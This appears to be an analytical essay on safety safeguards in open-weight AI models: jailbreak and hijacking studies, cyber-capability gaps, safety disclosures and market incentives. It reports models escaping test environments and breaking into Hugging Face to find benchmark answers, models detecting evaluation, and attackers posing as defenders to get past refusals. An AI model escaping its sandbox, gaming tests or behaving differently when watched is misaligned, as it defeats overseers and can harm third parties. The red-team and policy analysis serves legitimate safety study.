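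Some differences probably come from the country where a model is made. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, which fits the emphasis on content control in China's rules. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive. An ordinary test of coding or refusals would miss this, which supports the House committee's warning that standard evaluations may not detect every difference in how Chinese models behave.

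### American and European open models

Comparing open models with each other removes most of the confusion, and two studies allow this to some extent. The first is CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek, which included OpenAI's open model gpt-oss among its four American models. NIST's summary gives only a combined compliance rate of 8% for the American models under the jailbreak. If gpt-oss took that part of the test and the rate is a simple average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the three closed models refused everything. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models, which suggests that gpt-oss's rate was lower still. So in 2025 OpenAI had probably trained its open model to refuse far more reliably than DeepSeek had.

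The second is *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh. It compares two Chinese open models with Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Superagent.sh first gave the models standard public tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, protection of secrets and factual accuracy. An AI agent then devised about 60 new attacks on each model, changing its approach when one failed. An attack counted as successful if unsafe material appeared anywhere in the model's output, including its written reasoning.

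| Model | Country and type | Standard tests (out of 100) | Successful new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States, closed | 95.0 | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | China, open | 93.8 | 27 of 64 (42%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States, open | 93.6 | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China, open | 78.9 | 40 of 63 (63%) |

All three open models did far worse than the closed one against the new attacks. Nemotron, the American open model, ranked between the two Chinese ones, though the difference between it and Kimi, one of the Chinese models, is small enough to be chance. Nemotron resisted jailbreaks better than either Chinese model, with 2 of 12 attempts succeeding, but it was the easiest to hijack, with 11 of 12 succeeding. These results suggest that whether a model is open and who developed it matter more than which country it comes from.

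The study is too small to settle the question. The agent chose different attacks for each model, minor lapses counted as much as serious ones, and another run would give different numbers. Ubicloud also recommends adding a layer of guardrails, so a large gap between models with and without it suited its argument. The standard tests can also mislead, because they are public and developers can train models to pass them. Three of the four models scored almost the same on these tests but very differently under new attacks.

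Neither study covers an open model from Meta, Amazon or Mistral. Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo appeared after both studies were finished. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open filter that hosts can use with other models, but this doesn't show how Mistral's own models behave without a filter. The available comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence about the safeguards on European open models.

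A better test would run the newest open models from all three places on the same servers, without filters and with the same attacks. Testers could then compare American and Chinese closed models through their developers' services. One Chinese candidate is Qwen 3.7 Max, since Alibaba decided in May 2026 not to publish its weights, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog.

### How far open models trail closed ones

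The harm that weak safeguards allow depends on what a model can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular similarly placed GLM-5.2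 in the same range as several closed models from the previous months, but found it less reliable on long tasks.

A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge (TechInformed, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-run company.

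Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose implied about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers had never seen. Raschka's more recent estimate of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has shrunk, although he used a different method.

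When AISI published its estimate in July, it said nobody could yet tell whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai partly answered that question in August with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work.

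Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks that involved breaking into compiled software. In a passage that Willison quotes, its researchers report that GLM-5.3 gained full control over what the target program did in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. By about the end of August, anyone could therefore download a model with an ability that Anthropic first saw in a closed model in April.

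Mythos Preview was no longer the leading model by then. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, with 84.5% against 83.8%.

### Why an unchanged safeguard matters more over time

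The number of successful attacks depends on how often a model agrees to help and how often its help works. If attackers make N requests, the model refuses a share r of them, and its help works with probability p, the expected number of successful attacks is N(1 − r)p. For example, if attackers make 1,000 requests, the model refuses 90%, and its help works 1% of the time, one attack succeeds on average. If a later model refuses just as often but its help works 10% of the time, ten succeed. The developer would have to raise the refusal rate to 99% to keep the number at one.

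The exploit tests show how quickly p can rise. In the joint British and American assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%. A month later, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's methods may have differed somewhat from those of the joint assessment, but the scores for leading American models were similar, at 78.0% for Mythos 5 in Z.ai's results and an average of 76.2% in the joint assessment, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). An open model released in August could therefore do much more damage than one released in June with the same safeguards.

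Low prices add to the danger because they let attackers make more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try about 45 times as often with DeepSeek. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past those refusals.

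The formula doesn't account for what defenders do before open models catch up. If the best closed models can find a type of flaw several months before open models can, software companies with access to the closed models can use that time to fix it, and p falls for everyone who installs the fix. AISI regards this preparation time as one of the main reasons to measure the gap between closed and open models. As the gap shrinks, companies have less time to fix flaws before the ability to find them reaches people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

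## Are developers adding safeguards or dropping them as competition grows?

Chinese developers have rarely published safety results for their models. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 had results by the time they launched. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

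These figures measure what companies publish, and some may have tested their models privately. The 857 releases came from only nine companies, so many must be small models or minor variants that need less testing. The count also covers almost six years as a whole, so it does not show whether disclosure improved or worsened. Late publication still matters for open models, because people may have downloaded the weights before a warning appears. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in September 2025, eight months after it released the model.

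SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures do not show whether American or European developers of open models publish more. The closest comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score mostly American companies on how much they disclose about their models, including their safety, training data and use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed the questions and the list of companies.

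Some American companies also launched closed models before publishing their safety results, or without publishing them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

### What changed in the second half of 2026

DeepSeek's system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In November 2026 the company paid an outside group to test a model and publish the results, which few Chinese developers had done before. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and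 the two agreed on the fee in advance.

Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro was much safer than the April version, although determined attackers could still get around its safeguards. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found that a newer model, V4.1 Flash, did better than earlier V4 models in several tests. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The agreement between a paid tester and an unpaid one makes it more likely that DeepSeek's safeguards improved. However, both groups noticed that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, so the models may behave worse in ordinary use.

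The assessment came more than three months after DeepSeek released the model, too late to affect the decision to publish its weights. Concordia also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers, as classification societies do with the shipowners who pay them. Agreeing on a fee in advance protects one report from pressure, but the assessor can still hope to be hired again.

In August 2026, Tencent launched a preview of its Hy4 model and published the weights at the same time (Tencent, 2026). In its developer notes, *Hy4 Preview*, the company wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks", referring to the model's performance rather than its safety.

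Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test the final version of Hy4 before release (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026). It launched the model on November 4 and published the weights 16 days later with a safety evaluation card (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). In a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke describes an 81-page system card and calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of such risks in one.

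Tencent says it also trained Hy4 on defensive security data, and *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in training to reduce misuse. But the preview, which has the same number of parameters, has been available since August. Someone who finds the final version too restrictive can use the preview instead, though it is less capable. Tencent published the weights of the smaller Hy4 flash more quickly, two days after launch (*Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment*, TechNode, 2026).

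Z.ai had already staged GLM-5.3's release in August and delayed its weights for safety work. By late November it had released a successor, GLM-5.4, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. A delay sets a company back more when it releases a new model every few months, so the main test of this practice is whether Z.ai repeats it.

According to Thorbecke, Alibaba went furthest in adding safeguards, putting new guardrails on its latest flagship model and keeping a more powerful version closed. Because that version is closed, Alibaba's strongest model keeps all its system-level safeguards.

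### How Moonshot weakened its own model

In July 2026, British and American testers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against hacking, four days before the model's weights were due for release (Forkast, 2026). Moonshot went ahead with the release.

In October, Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

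Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual defences switched on. The table gives Moonshot's results, including two that appear in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

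| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. Its success rate would have risen by about 57 percentage points without the removal, which took away only a sixth of that gain. If these success rates held in real attacks and K3 refused 90% of attackers' requests, K3.1 Pro would have to refuse about 96% to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

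The modest effect fits earlier research showing that hacking knowledge is hard to filter out. An attacker could also teach the model some of the missing material from public sources. How much effort that would take is unknown, and it matters more than the 9.5 points, because developers remove the data to make the ability hard to restore.

Moonshot published a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, which few developers do. Because the company designed and ran the test itself, outsiders would need to repeat it on other tasks to know whether the effect is typical.

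### Why a relative standard lets risk grow

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. In practice, this standard depends on what other models can already do. According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months.

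A good argument for this standard is that an open model that trails closed ones adds less harm and leaves software companies some time to fix flaws. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

However, the standard only limits open models relative to closed ones, so it puts no limit on how dangerous they can become. Suppose the best closed models solve 40% of a hacking test in January, 60% in April and 80% in July. A developer that stays just behind the closed models of three months earlier could publish open models that solve almost 40% in April, almost 60% in July and almost 80% in October. The developer would keep its promise even though its open models would solve about twice as much of the test in October as in April.

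Comparing a new open model with closed models also understates how much its release adds to what attackers can do, because system-level safeguards keep most attackers from using closed models' full abilities. An open model that is slightly weaker than the closed ones may be the most useful model an attacker can get. The better comparison is with the best open model already available. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro passes this test too, because it scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the version trained with the security data would have failed.

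Even that comparison lets small increases add up, the problem Tse and colleagues warned about. If each new open model is allowed to make attackers 10% more successful than the last one did, ten releases in a row could make them about 2.6 times as successful. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but unless safeguards improve, it would also eventually stop the release of the most capable open models. Developers whose business depends on openness therefore have a reason to prefer a relative standard.

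### Competitor clauses in American safety policies

American companies have written a similar comparison into their policies, but for safeguards rather than capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

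In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It does not list specific conditions, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI has promised to stay stricter than its rival. This prevents a simple downward spiral, because two companies that each make this promise can't both relax. The danger is a third company without such a promise, which can lower the level the others have to beat.

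Open models could easily trigger such a clause because they have no system-level safeguards once someone downloads them. GLM-5.3 may already have met OpenAI's condition for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST identified it as the open model most capable of cyberattacks, and that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip its safeguards. Even so, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have used its clause to relax the safeguards on a particular model. A company could also respond to a competitor without invoking a written clause, for example by shortening its tests.

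Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still committed to pausing if it could not make a sufficiently dangerous model safe.

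In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk, and to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the danger of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

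This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because a senior executive cited competition as a reason. But the commitment concerned when to stop developing a closed model, and Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies with closed models. The change therefore supports the theory that competition weakens safeguards, though it doesn't show that foreign open models were responsible.

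### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision to publish weights in 2025 is more clearly linked to foreign open models. On January 31, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a new strategy. The company had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it said that open models would help people in emerging markets, organisations with small budgets and customers who need to run AI on their own machines. Altman also said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. DeepSeek was probably not the only reason for the release, since customers had wanted such a model for years, but these statements strongly suggest that Chinese competition played a part.

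In July 2025, despite competition, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI had already filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI then acted as a well-equipped attacker would, training gpt-oss to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at dangerous tasks. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to work as an agent on practice break-ins. This kind of test suits open models much better than counting refusals, because it measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

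The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level the company defined as high risk. It was also at most slightly better at biology than existing open models, including DeepSeek's. OpenAI used both comparisons to justify the release. The comparison with other open models would allow each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last. But the high-risk level was a fixed limit that did not change when rivals released more dangerous models. Moonshot's standard for K3.1 Pro has no fixed limit.

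Chinese competition thus pushed OpenAI to give up its system-level safeguards on this model, but the release also led the company to develop a more demanding test than developers of open models usually ran.

### What could explain the tightening in China

One possible cause of the Chinese changes is the example set by foreign rivals. Inferential Gap, a newsletter, finds that American AI leaders have heavily shaped how Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thinks about safety. Tang cites their warnings and American companies' delayed releases. A few months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking ability. In this case a strict rival seems to have encouraged caution, whereas the theory of a race to the bottom is about lax rivals.

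Pressure from Beijing probably mattered more. China published draft export controls on some AI hacking technology about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have removed the security data earlier, during training, so the draft cannot have been the original reason. But the Commerce Ministry had already discussed limits on foreign access with Z.ai and Alibaba, and the official safety framework of September had warned about open models.

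President Xi Jinping has encouraged both openness and control. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan notes that Xi used much stronger language than usual about the speed of AI development and called for constant improvement in measures against "loss of control". In Chinese policy, the phrase can mean losing human control of AI or losing the state's control of society. Sheehan expects people throughout the system to cite Xi's words to support their own aims. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* treats what appears to be the same speech as strong support for keeping models open. The two messages give developers a good reason to keep publishing weights while showing officials that they take the risks seriously, much as Tencent and Moonshot did.

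Real attacks may have added to the pressure. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool that was made in China and ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee, which wants the United States to use less Chinese AI, presents the breaches as an early warning. The breaches do not show that the attacker needed a Chinese model, or that stronger refusals would have stopped a tool built for legitimate security tests.

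The breaches came too late to explain Z.ai's delay in August. They may have influenced Moonshot's announcement on October 24, but the company would have had to react and retrain its model within about four weeks. They could more easily have affected DeepSeek, whose model the attacker reportedly used and whose outside assessment appeared in late November. Moonshot had also been embarrassed in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

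Chinese developers also have to protect their reputation in the United States. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and the House committee spent seven months examining how American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. A developer can show a published outside assessment to worried customers and officials, whether or not it makes the model safer.

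These explanations overlap. Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all focused their safeguards on hacking just after open models became good at it, so the most likely explanation is that the growing danger alarmed the developers and the government at about the same time. The models still became more dangerous overall, since K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3 despite its new safeguard.

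Alibaba may have kept its strongest model closed for commercial reasons, because a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Alibaba closed its model mainly to earn more, the extra protection is a side effect and could disappear if Alibaba later decided that publishing the weights would win more customers.

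## Do the users of open models reward safeguards?

Most users seem to choose open models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt, not because their safeguards are weak. Users' reasons affect whether developers will race to weaken safeguards. A developer that makes its model refuse more will lose users who want fewer refusals, but it can keep those who mainly want a low price, as long as the added safeguard adds little to the price and doesn't get in the way of ordinary work.

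### What three companies told Congress

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese open models and published their report in November 2026. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. The committees concluded that cost, customisation and near-leading performance were driving adoption, and did not list weak safeguards among the attractions.

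Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had not paid any Chinese developer. Because the weights are free, such companies pay only for computing and engineers.

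*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One of them is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A buyer in that position could quickly drop a model with poor safeguards, if it cared enough about them, or one that refused too often.

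People who use products built on open models often can't choose the underlying model for its safeguards. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only when an independent developer worked it out. Until then, programmers using Cursor couldn't reward or punish Moonshot for its safeguards.

Both committee chairmen are Republicans who want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, so the committees were not neutral. In the full title of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The committees also picked three companies that already used Chinese models, so the investigation reveals little about why other companies decided against them. The three companies had reason to be careful, since few would tell a hostile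 committee that they liked a Chinese model because it refused less. Still, cost is a believable explanation in Airbnb's case, because a model that summarises support calls will rarely be asked for anything it would refuse.

### Shares of use and shares of spending

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the year before the report, according to Bot Mutiny. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download one model and serve millions of people with it, or download ten models and use none of them.

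OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measures use more directly by counting tokens. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, while the other three, all American, handled 19 trillion, or 9%. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone handled about 80 trillion.

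Spending looks quite different from token volume. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, gives OpenRouter's figures for software implementation, the task on which OpenRouter's customers spend the most. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. A model that handles ten times as many tokens as its rival at a twentieth of the price per token earns half as much, so DeepSeek can easily lead on volume without leading on revenue.

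OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because many large companies buy directly from a developer or host models themselves. But their spending is hard to explain if users mainly want fewer refusals. Programmers pay a high price for Claude even though Anthropic blocks some security work on it. The investor Tunguz (2025) saw the same pattern in OpenRouter's data a year earlier and concluded that even drastic differences in cost do not fully shift demand. Customers kept using closed models for the most important work, while those who cared more about price used open models for large volumes of work.

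The price differences can be large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on agent tasks and cost roughly half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In the British AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking costs, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than an older Claude model.

American companies responded by competing on price. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, while Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. These companies know better than outsiders why customers leave, so their response suggests that price was a large part of the reason. Price competition can still harm safeguards indirectly, because a developer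 that earns less per token has less money for testing and for running filters.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

One company did turn away from American models because of a safeguard. From July 9 to July 13, 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software Artifactory. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

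Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible, and it wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The commercial providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused a large part of the work.

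The security team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model there also meant the team didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. So Hugging Face might have had good reason to use an open model even if Claude would have done the analysis, although the company tried the commercial models first.

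David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, used the case to argue that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) quotes him and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. Delangue said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's own disclosure was more restrained and called the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

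Sacks leaves out why the developers block such work. In other recent breaches, teiss reports, attackers tricked models into helping them by pretending to be defenders. A model that believes everyone who claims to be investigating an attack will also help attackers who make that claim.

Nobody has counted how often refusals drive away legitimate customers. Sacks also cited a case in which Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to handle, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is one developer's claim. The known examples all involve security work, where attackers and defenders can make the same request. They are not evidence that companies leave because a model won't help with weapons or fraud.

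Closed developers can respond by checking who the customer is. OpenAI (2026) gave Hugging Face trusted access after the incident. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access that Anthropic had for approved security workers by October 2026. The lowest level covers incident response and the analysis of malicious code, the work that Hugging Face had needed to do. Applicants must prove their identity and have certain security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

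A two-day wait would take up half of a four-day attack, so a company needs to apply before it is attacked. Anthropic also normally retains data from customers in the programme, which would be a drawback for a company that doesn't want to share stolen credentials. Approved users may still face some refusals, Anthropic warns. Even so, the programme lets Anthropic win back defenders without giving everyone the same help.

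### What buyers pay to protect

If buyers are selfish, we would expect them to value safeguards that protect themselves but not those that protect strangers. How they handle data fits the first half of this prediction. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on American servers, which the House committees agreed substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Two early government bans on DeepSeek followed similar reasoning, and neither was about whether its models would help a criminal. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia barred the company's products from government devices on security grounds.

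A survey published by the consulting firm McKinsey in March 2025 also found that companies were more likely than a year earlier to be managing three risks of generative AI that can cost the companies themselves money: inaccuracy, cyberattacks and copyright infringement.

Agent hijacking is a harder test because the buyer bears much of the loss, and here the evidence for the prediction is weaker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was one of the three most-used American models on OpenRouter, although it had been the easiest of four models to hijack in Superagent.sh's small study. Many buyers may not know about such results, or may use the model for tasks in which nobody can send it hidden instructions. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies "ignore security and safety issues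 in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That is too strong for Airbnb, which took at least one precaution, but it may describe buyers who never ask how easily a model can be hijacked.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public wants it to refuse some requests, because the company would be embarrassed and might be sued if the chatbot explained how to build a bomb. The company can add these refusals itself. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, checks text and images against rules that the host writes in plain language, according to The Next Web. But such a filter protects only the company's own service, and the company gains nothing if the underlying model also refuses to help a stranger who downloads it.

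Government buyers have done little to fill that gap. A July 2025 executive order told American federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, qualities that matter to the people who read the answers. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, a very large customer, tried to cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Those restrictions protected people other than the customer.

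The House committees' proposed ban on Chinese-developed models would not reward safeguards either, because it depends only on where a model comes from. It would cover federal systems and contract work, and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. The committees also recommend systematic evaluations of Chinese models, which could encourage safeguards if buyers acted on the results.

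Insurers could make companies care about harm to others by charging more to cover riskier models. So far, some insurers have moved towards refusing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. Such an exclusion applies whichever model a company uses, so it gives the company a reason to be careful with AI but no discount for choosing a safer model.

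### Who wants a laxer model?

Some people specifically want models with weaker safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, found a growing number of open models that people had altered to bypass safeguards.

However, these users can download the altered models, so they do not need the original developer to weaken its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the share of harmful requests that Z.ai's newest open model refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A developer that released a laxer model to please these users would get bad publicity and few extra customers.

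Recent releases also suggest that developers can add safeguards and keep their users. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several outside safety tests, and it is by far the most-used model on OpenRouter. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a month later the model ranked second in spending on software implementation. Both models might have done better without the changes, and nobody has compared two models that match in price and ability but differ in how much they refuse. Still, their success would be surprising if customers strongly preferred models with weaker safeguards.

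Buyers therefore mostly reward low prices and good performance, and weak safeguards are a by-product that few of them notice or pay to avoid. TechRadar reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed limits on Chinese open models, and their argument was about cost. Buyers' indifference still puts some pressure on developers. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model for misuse releases it later and gets almost nothing back from its customers, so a rival that skips the extra testing gains an advantage even though nobody asked it to.

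Security work is the main exception, and it may grow. As attackers use AI more often, more companies will need models that can read malicious code and test whether a flaw is dangerous. An open developer cannot check who downloads its weights, so making a model more useful to defenders also makes it more useful to attackers.

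## Which of the forces that raised standards elsewhere could work on open models?

The people who choose among open models are mostly the users who download them, whereas shipowners choose their ships' flags and managers choose where their companies are incorporated. No open-model developer is known to have moved abroad to escape safety rules, but DoorDash told Congress that it could drop most of the Chinese models it uses almost immediately.

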